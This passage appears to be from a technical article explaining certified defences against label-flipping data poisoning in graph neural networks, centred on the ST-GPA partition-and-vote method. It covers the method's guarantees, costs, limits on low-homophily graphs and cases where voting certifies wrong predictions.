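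Another option is to reuse labels. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) lets each training example contribute to several models, and reports stronger guarantees than ordinary partitioning. But one flipped label can then change several votes, and the proof has to count all of them. Gosch and colleagues instead give each model extra labels that it infers itself.

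### Pseudo-labels inside each group

The method of Gosch and colleagues is called ST-GPA, short for Self-Training Graph Partition Aggregation. A hash of each labelled node's features determines its group. Every model can use all the nodes, features and edges, but only its own group's labels. For each group, the method then does the following:

1. Spread the group's labels over the whole graph with label spreading, using $\alpha = 0.9$.
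2. For each class, take the 50 nodes with the highest scores and add them to the training set with that class as their pseudo-label.
3. Train a GNN on the enlarged set, and add the 50 nodes per class that it classifies with the most confidence.
4. Train a final GNN on all the labels and pseudo-labels.

The final networks vote. On Cora ML, the first round of pseudo-labels alone can turn a group's ten labels into about 360.

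A wrong label can now produce dozens of wrong pseudo-labels, but this does not weaken the guarantee. Each group's pseudo-labels depend only on its own labels and on the features and edges, which the attacker cannot change. They train only that group's model, so one flipped label still affects only one model. The proof already assumes that the attacker controls that model's vote.

The guarantee would fail if the groups shared information that came from the labels. For example, if all the models trained on pseudo-labels chosen by the whole vote, one flipped label could change a shared pseudo-label and, through it, many models. Tuning has the same risk, because a flipped validation label could change the settings for every model. Gosch and colleagues avoid this by fixing the settings in advance and not using the validation set.

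The proof requires only that the labels in one group cannot affect the training of another group's model, so the nodes, which are connected by edges, do not need to be independent.

#### Why propagation comes first

Gosch and colleagues tried different orders on all their datasets and found that propagation followed by self-training generally worked best, because there are few labels at the start. Their GCN has eight hidden units, and Cora ML has 2,879 features per node, so the first layer alone contains about 23,000 weights. A network that learns these from five labels will make many mistakes, and self-training would turn its most confident mistakes into training data.

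Label spreading has no weights to learn. It uses the edges directly, and where homophily is high, the nodes closest to a labelled node are likely to share its label. The GNN then starts with several hundred labels, most of them probably correct, and can use the features to find nodes that the edges alone would miss.

On Cora ML, 50 to 200 pseudo-labels per class worked well in each round, while one or ten gave the GNN too little to learn from. With 600 or more per class, their quality suffered, which is unavoidable on a graph with only 2,810 nodes for seven classes. Varying $\alpha$ between 0.01 and 0.99 hardly mattered.

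Gosch and colleagues also compared label spreading with ParWalks, a method based on random walks that requires inverting a matrix, which is slow for large graphs. The two methods had similar certified accuracy on most datasets, but label spreading's was about ten percentage points lower on Citeseer. A defender with a small graph might therefore prefer ParWalks.

### Accuracy and certified accuracy on graphs

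Pseudo-labels raised the vote's clean accuracy to 70–80% in most of the label-flipping tests. It reached around 80% with all three main GNN designs, GCN, GAT and APPNP. Certified accuracy also fell more slowly than with ordinary partitioning as the budget grew. The improvement held on Cora ML, PubMed and ogbn-arxiv, where Gosch and colleagues used 9,600 labels for 40 classes.

Comparing the vote with a single unpartitioned GCN understates the accuracy lost by voting. That GCN scored 78.8% on Cora ML without pseudo-labels, and it might have scored higher with them. An unpartitioned APPNP reached 85.1%, about five percentage points above the vote's roughly 80%.

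The limit of $k/2$ is low at the group sizes that worked. On Cora ML, 80 groups allow a certificate for at most 40 flips, or 4.7% of the labels. On PubMed, 500 groups allow one for at most 250 flips, or 4.2% of the 5,915 labels. Certified accuracy is zero above these budgets, so the guarantee covers little more than the smallest budget in Lingam and colleagues' attack tests. It does not cover attacks that flip 10% or 30% of the labels.

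Missing classes lower the limit further for some nodes. A class with a seventh of the labels would be absent from about 21% of the ten-label groups, or 17 of the 80, and label spreading cannot predict a class missing from its group. If the 17 models built on those groups all voted for the same wrong class and the other 63 were right, the certificate would cover 23 flips instead of 40. A rarer class, with a tenth of the labels, would be missing from 28 groups, and the same calculation gives 12 flips.

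Gosch and colleagues also compared ST-GPA with the exact certificate from *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* on a small two-class version of Cora ML. The table gives certified accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation.

| Method | 5% of labels flipped | 10% of labels flipped |
|---|---|---|
| ST-GPA | 66.5 ± 17.8 | 36.2 ± 1.4 |
| Exact certificate | 68.7 ± 6.8 | 32.6 ± 2.0 |

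At 5%, the difference is tiny compared with the spread between runs. At 10%, ST-GPA has a small lead, which is a good result given that its certificate is only a lower bound and each group can have had at most five labels. The lead means that the vote was at least as robust as the infinitely wide network. It does not mean that the exact certificate missed anything, because the two methods certify different models. ST-GPA is also far easier to use on large graphs, where the exact certificate is too slow.

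Training many models was practical in these tests. Training one group on Cora ML took 6.4 seconds on an older graphics card, so 80 groups take less than nine minutes. PubMed's 500 groups take about 23 minutes at 2.7 seconds each. The pseudo-label steps take up roughly two thirds of the time. A defender can also train the groups in parallel.

#### How close the guarantee is to the truth

The vote may survive far more flips than its certificate guarantees. The only attack that Gosch and colleagues ran on their method changed edges rather than labels, and they computed it against a single GCN. It did little damage to a vote of 800 models with the edges divided among them. They consider adaptive attacks on such votes an open problem, because an attacker would have to account for the partition and the training of many networks.

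For label flips on Cora ML, however, a simple search could find attacks that match the guarantee. Each flip affects only one group, so testing it means retraining one model. Testing all six wrong classes for each of the 843 labels would take 5,058 runs of 6.4 seconds, or about nine hours on one graphics card. The results would show, for every node, which models change their vote after a single flip. Where enough models switch to the runner-up, the attacker can combine those flips into a matching attack.

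A defender could use the same results to strengthen the certificate. If no single flip can change a model's vote, an attacker needs at least two flips to change it, and EnsembleCert can take this into account. In the example with 50, 20 and 10 votes, suppose only 10 of the 50 models in the majority could change their vote after a single flip. The guarantee would then rise from 15 flips to 20.

### Graphs and attackers outside the guarantee

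Low homophily makes the pseudo-labels unreliable. Gosch and colleagues measured this on synthetic graphs with 774 nodes and 50 groups. ST-GPA began to help when about 60% of edges joined nodes of the same class, and gave strong results above 70%. Cora ML, Citeseer and PubMed are above 70%, but Actor is far below 60%. The vote's guarantee still holds on a graph with low homophily, because the proof does not depend on the quality of the models, but it protects few correct predictions.

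The label certificate also assumes that the attacker cannot change features or edges. Every model uses the whole graph, so one changed edge could affect all the votes. Changed features could also move labels between groups. *Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2025) certifies votes against changes to edges, nodes and features, but not labels.

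Gosch and colleagues have a version of ST-GPA that divides both labels and edges among the groups and adds predicted edges as well as pseudo-labels. On the smaller graphs, this division left each group with so little information that they could use only about ten groups, and the certificates were hardly usable even against one changed label or edge.

### Stable predictions that are wrong

A vote's guarantee, like an exact certificate, can apply to a wrong prediction. Voting can also replace a correct prediction with a wrong one and certify the wrong one.

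In the six-node graph, for example, suppose each of the four labels forms its own group and each model uses label propagation. The model trained on the label at $a$ has only a positive label, so it predicts positive for every node. The models trained on the labels at $b_1$, $b_2$ and $b_3$ predict negative for every node. The vote at $u$, whose true class is positive, is therefore three to one for negative. If negative wins ties, this wrong prediction is certified against one flip. Label propagation with all four labels classifies $u$ correctly, although flipping the label at $a$ would make it predict negative.

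No other voting rule could both keep $u$ correct and certify it, because $a$ is the only evidence for its class. In larger graphs, the same can happen to any small region or rare class whose labels fall into only a few groups, because the models trained on the other groups have no labels from it and outvote the rest. Since such nodes are few, average certified accuracy can be high even when nearly all of them are misclassified, so a defender who cares about rare classes should check certified accuracy for each class.
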